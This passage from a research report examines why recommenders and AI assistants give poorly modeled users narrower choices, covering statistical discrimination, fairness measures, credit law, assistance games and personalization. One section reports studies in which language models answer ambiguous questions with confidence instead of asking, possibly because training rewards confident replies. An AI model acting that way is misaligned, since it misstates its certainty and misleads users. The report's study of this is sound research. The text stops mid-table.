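A low threshold is harder to justify when protections are weak. In the example, failing to restrict a minor did nine times as much harm as restricting an adult, assuming the teen version would prevent all of that harm. If it prevents only a third, restricting a minor prevents 3 units of harm instead of 9, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The company should then not restrict the account with a 0.15 chance of belonging to a minor. Better crisis support would lower the threshold again and help teens without taking anything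 more from adults. Currently, some of the most effective limits, such as the ban on sexual role play, are also the ones a misclassified adult is most likely to run into.

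## Is this a distinct kind of unfairness?

Much of what happens to poorly modeled users is statistical discrimination, which economists have studied since the 1970s. But common fairness measures can miss it, because a system can pass any one of them and still offer some people fewer options they want. In the United States, credit law doesn't protect people whose only disadvantage is a lack of data.

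### A noisy signal and a bar

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described employers who can't observe a worker's skill directly and so rely partly on the average for the worker's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model. An employer sees a test score that equals the worker's true skill plus random error. The employer's best estimate of the skill is

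estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × score

The estimate is another case of shrinkage. The weight γ is the reliability of the score, which is the variance of true skill divided by the sum of the variances of true skill and error. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for pure noise.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of skill, with a mean of 50, and an employer's test has a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B. If someone in group A scores 70, the employer's estimate of their skill is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. For someone in group B with the same score, the estimate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. If the employer hires only people with an estimate above 60, it rejects the person from group B. People in group A need a score above 62.5 to be hired, while people in group B need one above 75.

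Low scores have the opposite effect. A score of 30 gives an estimate of 34 in group A but 42 in group B. The estimates for group B therefore stay closer to 50, with a standard deviation of 6.3 instead of 8.9. These are the shares of each group that pass different bars:

| Bar | People whose true skill is above the bar | Group A members who pass | Group B members who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69% | 71% | 79% |
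| 60 | 16% | 13% | 6% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.08% |

Noise makes members of group B less likely to qualify for selective options and more likely to qualify for undemanding ones. It hurts the group's skilled members most. Only 23% of those whose true skill is above 60 pass a bar of 60, compared with 64% of equally skilled people in group A.

If there is no bar and employers pay everyone their estimated productivity, noise doesn't lower a group's average pay, because low scorers gain what high scorers lose. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) reviews several additions to the model that produce a gap. In one, by Cornell and Welch, many candidates compete for a few places. As the number of candidates per place grows, the chance that the group with the clearer signals takes every place approaches 100%. A short list drawn from a huge catalog works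 somewhat like this, except that the candidates are films. A film whose appeal to a user is hard to estimate will rarely have one of the ten highest estimates.

In Aigner and Cain's own version, employers dislike risk and subtract a penalty proportional to the variance that remains after the test. In the example, that variance is 20 for group A and 60 for group B. If the penalty is a tenth of the variance, the average member of group A is rated 48 and the average member of group B 44, although both are really 50. Recommenders that subtract a margin for uncertainty do much the same thing.

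Aigner and Cain doubted that such models explained much discrimination in the labor market. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, less cautious employers can profit by hiring people whom others underpay, and test makers have a reason to develop better tests. The risk model also predicts that low scorers from the group that the test measures less reliably will earn more than others with the same scores, and Aigner and Cain knew of no data showing this. Competition may help poorly modeled users less than it helps workers, because a rival streaming service usually has no more data on a newcomer than the first service had.

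### Thin credit files

Mortgage lending provides better evidence that noise can restrict people's options even apart from differences in group averages. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their income, mortgages and probable race or ethnicity. They then tested how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted which mortgage applicants would fall seriously behind on their debts over the next two years. Rejected applicants have no new mortgage to default on, so the researchers looked at other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

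Accuracy here is the chance that the credit score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. It was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

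Changing the algorithm did little to narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson tried this because the law bars lenders from using race in a credit score and most of the data come from the majority, which might have caused the gap. They trained a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight. Differences in the credit files, such as a short history, past defaults or only one type of loan, accounted for about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no past defaults, perhaps because their incomes were more volatile and a first default was harder to predict.

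The researchers estimated how much the noise harms people by fitting a model of a lender to the data. About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50% of other applicants. When they made credit scores in the model equally precise for both groups and left everyone's actual risk unchanged, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, about half the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

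According to the paper's summary, equal precision can cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, but this doesn't hold for low-income applicants' approval rates, which rose by only 0.8 points. More precise scores helped some of these applicants but showed that lenders had been approving others by mistake. As in the hiring example, noise had helped some people and hurt others. These results come from a simulation that assumes bell-shaped noise and competitive lenders, and no one has run the experiment with real lenders.

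The gap in average credit scores between Black and White Americans comes mainly from late payments in early adulthood, most often on phone and utility bills, rather than from noise. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked census, tax and credit records for more than 25 million people. About 91% had a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race, parents' income or hometown, but in 2020 the average score was 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. These results are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, since a person can have a credit file that is too thin to predict much. Minority applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data also had a higher average risk of default, so better information closed only part of the gap in approvals.

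Thin files can also perpetuate themselves. Someone who can't get a loan can't build the repayment record that would help them get one later.

### Testing the usual fairness measures

If this harm were only a familiar kind of unfairness, familiar measures such as calibration should detect it. An estimate is calibrated if it means the same thing for everyone, so that among people whom a lender gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% of each group default.

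The estimates in the hiring example are calibrated for both groups, and the same numbers can describe films. Suppose a catalog has 1,000 films, and each of two viewers would like about 159 of them, meaning they would rate them above 60. The service recommends every film with an estimate above 60. Its estimates have a reliability of 0.8 for the well-modeled viewer and 0.4 for the poorly modeled one. The well-modeled viewer gets 132 recommendations and would like 102 of them, while the poorly modeled viewer gets 57 and would like 36. The system is perfectly calibrated, since films with an estimate of 65 would get an average rating of 65 from either viewer, but the poorly modeled viewer is offered only about a third as many films they would like.

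Other measures come from yes-or-no decisions such as loans, and Vassøy and Langseth explain how they apply to recommenders. Statistical parity requires every group to have the same chance of a yes. Equal opportunity requires that people who should get a yes receive one equally often in every group. Equalized odds adds that people who should get a no must also receive a yes equally often. A system can satisfy any one of these measures, or several others, while one person gets fewer relevant options:

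| Measure | What has to be equal | A case that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | How often each film is recommended | Both viewers get the same ten hits. One wants eight of them and the other wants none. |
| Equal accuracy | The share of recommended films that the viewer wants | One viewer wants 8 of 10 films and the other wants 4 of 5. |
| Calibration | How much viewers like films with the same estimate | One viewer gets 102 wanted films and the other gets 36, as above. |
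| Equalized odds | The share of wanted films that the system recommends, and the share of unwanted ones | The system recommends half the wanted films and a tenth of the others. Out of 100 films, one viewer wants 40 and gets 20 of them. The other wants 10 and gets 5. |

Not all of these cases are unfair. In the last one, the viewer with five wanted films may have picked a service with few films to her taste, which even a perfect recommender couldn't fix. A count of relevant options thus has the reverse problem, since it can make a system look unfair when its recommendations are as good as the catalog allows.

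Error rates are also a poor fit for recommenders. Vassøy and Langseth point out that a service usually fixes the length of a list, while the number of films people want varies, so someone who wants 500 films can't see most of them in a list of ten. Errors also have different consequences in recommendation than in lending. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may be delighted, but someone who is shown an unwanted film loses a place on the list.

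*User Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla, 2018) develops measures that compare individual users and don't require a protected group. One measure takes the share of the system's top picks for each user that reach that user's list, and calculates how unequal these shares are across users. If one person gets all five of their top picks and another gets three of five, the disparity is 12.5%. In a test on film ratings, the researchers adjusted recommendations so that the share of the catalog that reached at least one user rose from 1.6% to 60.5%. The disparity rose from 0.2% to 20.1%, because some users lost many more of their top picks than others.

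But the measure relies on the system's own predictions. If a system wrongly predicts that a documentary lover wants comedies and shows him its ten top-ranked comedies, he gets 100% of his predicted top picks and looks perfectly served. To detect the error, researchers would need to ask him what he wanted or see what he chooses from a wider selection.

### When two measures disagree

Fairness measures can also conflict, so a system may have to fail one to pass another. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate differences in late payment. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. The scores were too generous to Black borrowers by the standard of calibration.

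The result reverses for people who always pay on time. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article about the same research, reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after they were scored, Black people scored more than 30 points lower on average than White people. Bakker and colleagues call this kind of gap "balance bias".

Noise makes such conflicts hard to avoid. Suppose two groups have average creditworthiness of 40 and 60, and a signal has a reliability of 0.5 within each group. If the lender uses the group averages, a person whose true value is 60 gets an average estimate of 50 in the first group and 60 in the second. The estimates are calibrated, but good borrowers from the group with the lower average look worse than they are. If the lender ignores the groups, equally good borrowers get the same estimates on average. But people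 with a signal of 60 have an average true value of 50 in the first group and 60 in the second, so the estimates are no longer calibrated. Both problems would disappear with a perfect signal.

Real credit scores seem to fall in between. They can't use race directly, but a person's past debts may partly reveal it. Someone with a short but clean credit history has the most to lose from this, because the lender has little evidence to distinguish them from riskier people with similar files.

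### Counting options

To say that someone has less choice, one also needs a way to measure choice. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three simple conditions leave only one way to rank option sets by the freedom they offer, which is to count the options. The conditions are:

- Every set with only one option offers the same amount of freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
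- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more.

To see why, take four films, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A set with only *a* ties with a set with only *c*. Adding *b* to both makes {*a*, *b*} tie with {*b*, *c*}. Likewise, {*b*} ties with {*d*}, and adding *c* to both makes {*b*, *c*} tie with {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *d*}, although the two sets have no film in common. The same steps work for larger sets, so only a set's size matters.

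Under this rule, a newcomer offered ten bestsellers has as much freedom as a longtime user offered ten films she loves. Poorly modeled users would have less choice only if they got fewer items, as when an assistant refuses to answer their questions.

Pattanaik and Xu saw a problem with their own result because its third condition ignores how similar options are. A set with one thriller ties with a set with one documentary. If a second thriller is added to each, the first set has two thrillers and the second has a thriller and a documentary. The second set seems to offer more choice, but the two still tie when options are only counted. Measures of variety address this problem.

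The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options leaves out what they are worth to the person. If someone has three options that she considers terrible, it is odd to say that she has as much freedom as she would with three excellent ones. Sen argued that a judgment about a person's freedom has to take account of her preferences. The number of relevant options does so, but only crudely.

But preferences aren't all that matters. If freedom were just getting what one wants, a person with a single option would be completely free as long as she liked it. Sen himself distinguished a person who fasts from one who starves. Neither eats, but the one who fasts could have, so options people turn down can still matter. A list of only the films a viewer will choose might therefore leave out something valuable, even when the predictions are right. Preferences also adapt to what is available, as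 they did for the Argentine man who came to identify with a Mexican synthetic voice.

In later work, Pattanaik and Xu considered counting only options that a reasonable person might prefer. This suits poorly modeled users fairly well, because it doesn't require knowing exactly what they want. A newcomer could reasonably want drama, comedy or documentaries, so a list with all three would offer more freedom than a list of ten dramas. But someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and people with the rarest tastes are the most likely to have theirs excluded.

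### What might make it distinct

One argument for treating this as a separate kind of unfairness is that people can be harmed without belonging to a protected group. A person with a thin credit file, a new account or a love of silent films may have nothing else in common with other people the system models poorly. Treviranus makes the same point about many disabled people.

Most research on whether recommenders treat users fairly compares groups defined by traits such as gender, race or age. Vassøy and Langseth's survey leaves out work on balancing results between active and inactive users, because they thought it belonged with research on cold start. That choice is sensible for a survey, but it means the same disadvantage can count as a fairness problem if it affects women and a technical problem if it affects newcomers. Still, the lack of a protected group doesn't make the harm new. Leonhardt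 and colleagues had already measured fairness between individuals, and Aigner and Cain noted that under any imperfect test, some people are paid less than others with the same skill, even within a single group.

A better argument that this unfairness is distinct is that the people affected can't see it. Someone who is refused a mortgage knows it, but a viewer who is never shown a film he would have loved doesn't know he missed it. He can't compare his list with the one he would have had if the system knew him better. Often the company can't tell either, because the system can learn from a recommendation he skips but gets no data about a film it leaves out. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they reject, which is why Blattner and Nelson had to look at those people's other debts.

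This makes the harm harder to detect, but it may not be a different kind of unfairness. A job seeker who never hears about an opening because the employer advertised it elsewhere can't see what he missed either, but people would call that ordinary discrimination if the employer did it because of his race.

The main argument against calling this a distinct kind of unfairness is that the problem is just unequal accuracy. If the system predicted everyone's wants equally well, the gaps in the hiring and film examples would disappear. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, equalizing precision had a large effect for minority applicants, and it required no separate principle about freedom of choice.

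Unequal accuracy explains much of why some people get narrower choices, but measuring accuracy doesn't show how many options a person gets. At a bar of 45, the group with the less accurate estimates gets more options. In the equal-accuracy case in the table, one viewer gets half as many wanted films as the other, although the system is right 80% of the time for both. The number of options also depends on the company's rules, since the same newcomer got very different lists under the total-value and best-item rules.

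Another objection is that some people want fewer options. In experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, people tended to make better decisions with smaller sets of answers. Some of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed liked an assistant that steered them away from tiring social events. A short list can also save time, such as when someone wants only one good restaurant.

Some people's preference for short lists is a good reason not to measure fairness by the number of items. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the harm, because those people still want the right items. Someone who wants only one restaurant suggestion loses more from a bad guess than someone who gets twelve. Choosing a short list is also different from getting one because the system knows little about you.

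The mechanism, statistical discrimination, is an old one, but standard measures often overlook how it affects people's options. A company could look for this effect by reporting, alongside accuracy, how many relevant options each kind of user gets, including newcomers and people with rare tastes. Not every case is statistical discrimination, though, since a system can also misrecognize a rare accent or be unable to produce a particular voice.

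### How far the law reaches

Credit is a useful test of the law because a missing record can have serious consequences and two long-standing US laws cover credit decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) estimates that about 7 million American adults have no credit record and another 25 million have files too thin to score. An influential 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave a much higher figure for the first group, but the bureau later cut that figure roughly in half and raised its estimate of people with unscorable records by almost as many people.

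According to *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, a law review article, neither of the two main laws treats lacking a credit score as grounds for protection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate. A lender that rejects someone because of a report must tell them so. But agencies have no duty to create a file for someone without one, and lenders have no duty to report the payments that would build one.

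The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. Having no credit score isn't on the list. A recent immigrant has a claim if a lender rejects her because of her national origin, but probably not if it rejects her because she has no American credit history.

She might once have had an indirect argument under the theory of disparate impact, by which a neutral rule can be illegal if it excludes many more people from a protected group and the lender has no good business reason for it. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* reports that more than a quarter of Black and Latino adults have no score, so a rule against unscored applicants could affect them disproportionately. But the article reports no precedent for treating automatic rejection of unscored people as disparate impact, and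 lenders could argue that they need a score to judge risk. The article also cites an estimate that about half of unscored people may be high-risk borrowers.

That route has since narrowed. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use the theory under that law. The rule took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that courts may interpret the law itself differently.

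*Presumption of Creditworthiness* proposes changing the act so that lenders can't reject people just because they have no score. Lenders could still consider income, savings and other evidence that a person can afford a loan. The change would protect people who have nothing in common except a lack of data, but it would apply only to credit.

Existing credit laws don't cover film recommendations or a chatbot's social advice, where a person with rare tastes would have even less basis for a claim. Canada's accessibility standard comes closer to covering such cases, because harm can count under it without a group label, but it is usually voluntary and covers only disabled people.

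## Is it an alignment failure?

Narrower choices are clearly an alignment failure only when a system has reason to doubt its model of a person but acts as if that model were accurate. Alignment here means acting on what the particular user wants, and a system designed to do that can still fail because it can't tell what the user wants. Some language models answer ambiguous questions without checking what the user meant, but most of the evidence in earlier sections doesn't show whether systems disregarded reasons for doubt or just couldn't tell what users wanted.

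Suppose an assistant books a steakhouse for a vegetarian. If nothing he wrote suggested he was a vegetarian, the assistant lacked the information. If it estimated a 40% chance that he was, it had enough information to check first but didn't.

The first explanation fits most cases of misread users, because nothing prompts a system to ask when it is confident in a mistake. ChatGPT probably made this kind of mistake when it suggested Singapore take-out to someone in California. The autism audit can't show which explanation applies, because the models in it had no chance to ask.

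### What an unsure assistant should do

In an assistance game, the assistant has to find out what the person's goals are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the human's goals, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Learning about the human raises the robot's own payoff, so curiosity doesn't have to be programmed in.

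Suppose an assistant is choosing between a comedy and a documentary for someone to watch. The right film is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 for the time and annoyance. If the assistant is 95% sure the person wants a comedy, guessing is worth 0.95 and asking 0.9, so it should guess. If it is only 60% sure, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is still worth 0.9, so it should ask.

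The poorly modeled user therefore has to answer a question but ends up nearly as well off as the well-modeled one. Uncertainty leaves that user worse off by 0.05 instead of 0.35. The rule doesn't help someone who wants a documentary when the assistant is 95% sure they want a comedy, because the assistant picks the comedy without asking.

The question an assistant should ask depends on why it is uncertain. *Vision* (2026) suggests that an assistant relying mainly on what most people want should ask about a general preference, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in afternoon sun. If it already knows the general preference but the situation is unclear, it should ask about the situation, such as whether the user is working on a screen right now.

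An assistant can also respond to doubt by deferring. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot that loses confidence in its model of a person will typically choose not to act. This avoids imposing a wrong guess, but an assistant that held back whenever it was unsure would do less for the people it models poorly.

The theory also requires a lot from users. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person who needs office supplies makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she strongly prefers them and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does best by giving up 0.02 to teach the robot what she prefers. She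 would only do this if she understood how it interprets her choices, and few people understand a recommender that well.

### Do assistants act on their uncertainty?

Language models often don't ask for clarification, even on questions they would label ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But the models nearly always answered when simply given the questions, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

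Adding relevant Wikipedia passages led to even fewer clarifying questions, although the passages didn't make the models better at spotting ambiguity. Stored memories might similarly make a request look answerable to an assistant when it still has several meanings.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the second explanation, but it has weaknesses. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity was a bias toward that label. The researchers told the models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions. The models are also old, and ambiguity about a film title differs from uncertainty about a person's tastes.

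*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a more recent test, had three models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, follow instructions to place pieces, some of which were easy to confuse. All three responded to uncertainty, asking more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, and nearly all their questions named the confusable piece. But there were too few questions from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 to judge whether they came at the right moments.

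Su and Cardie think training is to blame, because it rewards replies that people rate as helpful, and a confident answer may score better than a question. If so, a better model of the user wouldn't be enough to stop a system from answering confidently instead of asking. More questions aren't always better, though. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems.

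### Keeping options open

An assistant can also help a person without guessing their goal, by giving them more control over what happens next. Researchers call this control "empowerment." In simple settings, it is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses the person's goal might open only door B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person can't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

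The researchers then simulated a person on a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the robot could move. These are the results of 100 trials for each kind of robot:

| What the robot assumed about the goal | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| One of two squares, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| One of two squares, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Any square | 50% | 2.3 |
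| Nothing; it maximized empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The second row resembles the case of an atypical user, whose goal isn't among those the system considers. The robot sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, so it never corrected the mistake. A silent-film fan who is offered only comedies has much the same problem.

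Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a spacecraft in a game, with help from an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully 33% of the time when training had rewarded the copilot for empowerment and 17% when it hadn't. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, which preserved the players' options but prevented them from landing.

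*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code. The assistant learns to write only what is predictable and then stop, so that the programmer makes the real decisions. Suppose it stops before the chance that the whole suggestion is right falls below 50%. Three words that are each 90% likely have a combined chance of 73%. Adding a fourth word that is 40% likely would lower that to 29%, so the suggestion ends after three words.

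In a test with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one that simply kept its suggestions short. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so each person accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other. They got fewer options from this assistant but seem to have felt less interrupted.

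This method may suit atypical users less well, because a language model determines what counts as predictable and the training examples were solutions written by Google's Gemma model, not by people. The study didn't test this, but a programmer with an unusual style might get very short suggestions, or longer, high-confidence ones in the usual style.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the less confident a system is about a person's preferences, the more it should do to preserve their future options. Under this rule, the least understood users would keep the most freedom, which is the opposite of the pattern this report is testing. But empowerment counts what a person could do regardless of whether any of it is worth doing, so Sen's objection to counting options applies here too.

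Giving one person more options can also leave others with fewer, as when an assistant reserves every good meeting room for a manager. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that helped one user while a bystander shared the space. Depending on the setup, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the environments. The rate varied a good deal with the assistant's objective, so a better objective could reduce the harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes one that shares power fairly across a population, again without relying on people's actual goals.

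### Training on pooled preferences

Many assistants learn people's preferences from pooled data. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. The reward model usually gives a reply the same score for every user.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied data that leaves out something affecting people's choices, such as who made the comparison. They call this hidden context, and they proved that the scores then rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average probability that people prefer a reply to another one.

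Their example is a college-admissions assistant that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose 80 of 100 users have high incomes and lose 1 unit each because the information is a minor nuisance, while the other 20 gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grants produces 200 units of benefit and 80 of harm, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out.

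More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The researchers proved that no method can always recover which reply is best on average, even with unlimited comparisons, because a comparison doesn't show how much someone cares. Pooling isn't always harmful, since the learned ranking matches the average value if hidden context affects every reply in the same random way. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people who hold them want something harmful.

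A model that gives each reply a single score can't represent the disagreement between the two groups of students. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of scores. One of these models favored harmful replies to trick prompts 32% of the time when replies were chosen by their average score, and 13% of the time when they were chosen by the low end of the range. Choosing by the low end might also suppress niche answers, since people disagree about those too. For the grants, asking whether the student needs help paying for college would be better.

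Individual assistance games don't remove this problem when one assistant serves many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that voting theory's impossibility results then apply, and that people may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

### Would individual training cost anyone anything?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a pooled model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning people with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses.

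That holds if the system can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Suppose instead that it identifies each person's preference correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 people, the pooled model satisfied the 60 who like directness. The personalized model satisfies 54 of those 60 and 36 of the other 40. This is a large improvement, from 60 people to 90, but six people who like directness no longer get the answers they want.

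The company could avoid those losses by adding caveats only for users who ask. If half of the 40 request them, the system satisfies 80 people and makes nobody worse off. The other 20, perhaps newcomers who don't know they can ask, gain nothing.

Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on a personalization benchmark, but these are averages, so some groups could still have done worse. *PAFO* (2026) tests this more directly. It found that existing personalized reward models were still less accurate for people with less common preferences, because common preferences dominated the training. Its training method raised accuracy for the minority and preserved it for the majority on two datasets. It therefore seems possible to serve the minority better without serving the majority worse, at least when predicting preferences, but personalization alone doesn't guarantee it.

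Other results suggest the gap may already be small in some systems. The personalized model in *P-GenRM* (2026) averaged 65.32% accuracy across all samples and 65.21% when every group of users counted equally. A few groups could still be badly served despite the similar averages, and the model was wrong about a third of the time.

Personalization can also cause harms that accuracy doesn't measure. Gârbacea lists lost privacy, manipulation and systems that lock people into their current values, all of which could affect the majority too. The paper proposes limits on what a system may personalize, and recommends that systems ask people about uncertain preferences instead of guessing. It treats cold start, the lack of data about new users, as an engineering problem that researchers are still working on, so individual training doesn't yet solve it.

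### Five days of personalized advice

A Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues), tested how personalization affects people who use an assistant repeatedly. It analyzed 992 people who talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey about their personality, health, work and values, and the third group's received neither.

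People in all three groups found the model more competent and useful as the days passed. Personalization didn't speed this up, make them feel closer to the model, or lead them to accept more impossible suggestions. In this kind of conversation, people who were always treated as newcomers apparently thought little worse of the advice. They could explain their situation as they talked, which a new member of a streaming service can't do.

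Personalization did have some effects. On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the advice. The group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations, so the instruction to personalize may have caused this, rather than stored information about them. After five days, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those in the group without personalization, whose comfort had fallen.

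The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues can't show whether personalization narrows choice, because they measured people's attitudes and behavior but didn't count the options in the replies or check whether better ones were missing. Someone who never hears about a good option can still rate the advice as useful. The models also worked from what people had stated and were not instructed to infer other traits, so the study doesn't cover much of what happens to people who are modeled poorly.

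The main analysis didn't compare well-modeled and poorly modeled people either. About a quarter of participants had a disability or long-term health condition, but the main results don't show whether personalization affected them differently. The researchers also excluded people whose survey answers were too sparse or too uniform to produce a detailed profile. Many of them may have answered carelessly, but some may have been people a profile-based assistant would serve worst.

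### Is this just inaccuracy?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still see no need to talk about alignment, because calling every wrong prediction "misaligned" adds nothing to calling it wrong. When a doctor misses a rare disease, nobody concludes that the doctor wanted something other than the patient's health. Likewise, a recommender can suggest the wrong films while doing what its designers intended, which is to predict what the person will like.

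The theory supports this view. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a general version of the silent-film example, in which a simplified model gives every majority user their favorite item and every minority user popular items they dislike. This happens without any bad motive or hidden goal in the system. The remedies are often ordinary too. Training on recordings of people with speech disabilities halved one system's errors for other people with such disabilities, without changing the system's purpose.

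Even an assistant's failure to ask questions may be a reasonable product decision. Asking takes time, and a company might rightly judge that most people would rather have a quick answer they can correct.

I find this argument persuasive for most of the evidence on accents, thin histories and rare tastes, but it can't explain cases where the same predictions lead to different treatment. The newcomer to the streaming service got ten dramas under one rule and a mix of three genres under another, even though both rules used the same estimate of his tastes. A skeptic can call the first rule a poor design choice instead of misalignment, and the label matters little. More data would help him only after he had used the service for a while, but changing the rule would give him two documentaries on the first day.

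## What widens choice for these users, and what does it cost?

Asking new users a few well-chosen questions gets them options that suit them better, but in a 2026 test, asking five questions scored only about five points out of 100 higher than assuming average preferences. Giving people with unusual tastes more weight in training, or a separate model, can help them, but it sometimes makes results worse for other users. People whom a system has modeled wrongly need a way to correct it, but there is little evidence yet on how well such controls work.

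### Choosing which questions to ask

Few people will answer 15 questions before getting help with a math problem. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use links among preferences to learn more from each answer. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, for instance, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The method learns these links from other people's complete preference profiles and then follows these steps with each new user:

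1. It predicts every preference the user hasn't stated and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. For each question it could ask, it estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty, averaging over the possible answers according to how likely they are.
3. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction, updates its predictions and chooses again.
4. After five questions, it predicts the full profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a language model writes a reply to fit.

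Suppose earlier users came in two equally common types, casual and formal. Humor appeals to 90% of casual users and 10% of formal ones, while half of each type want citations. The system is then equally unsure whether a new user wants humor and whether they want citations, giving each a 50% chance. It asks about humor because the answer would move the chance that the user is casual from 50% to either 90% or 10%, while an answer about citations would leave it at 50%.

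If the user says yes, the system can also better predict preferences it hasn't asked about. Suppose 80% of casual users and 20% of formal users want everyday examples. If the answer raises the chance that this user is casual from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance that they want everyday examples rises from 50% to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

The next question depends on the user's previous answer. In an example from the paper, a user who wanted a conversational tone got a question about humor next, while a user who rejected that tone got one about formal definitions.

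Bose and colleagues tested the method on questions from four subjects. In the table, 0 is the score of a reply written with no information about the user and 100 is the score of a reply written with the user's full profile:

| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Math | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume average preferences | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
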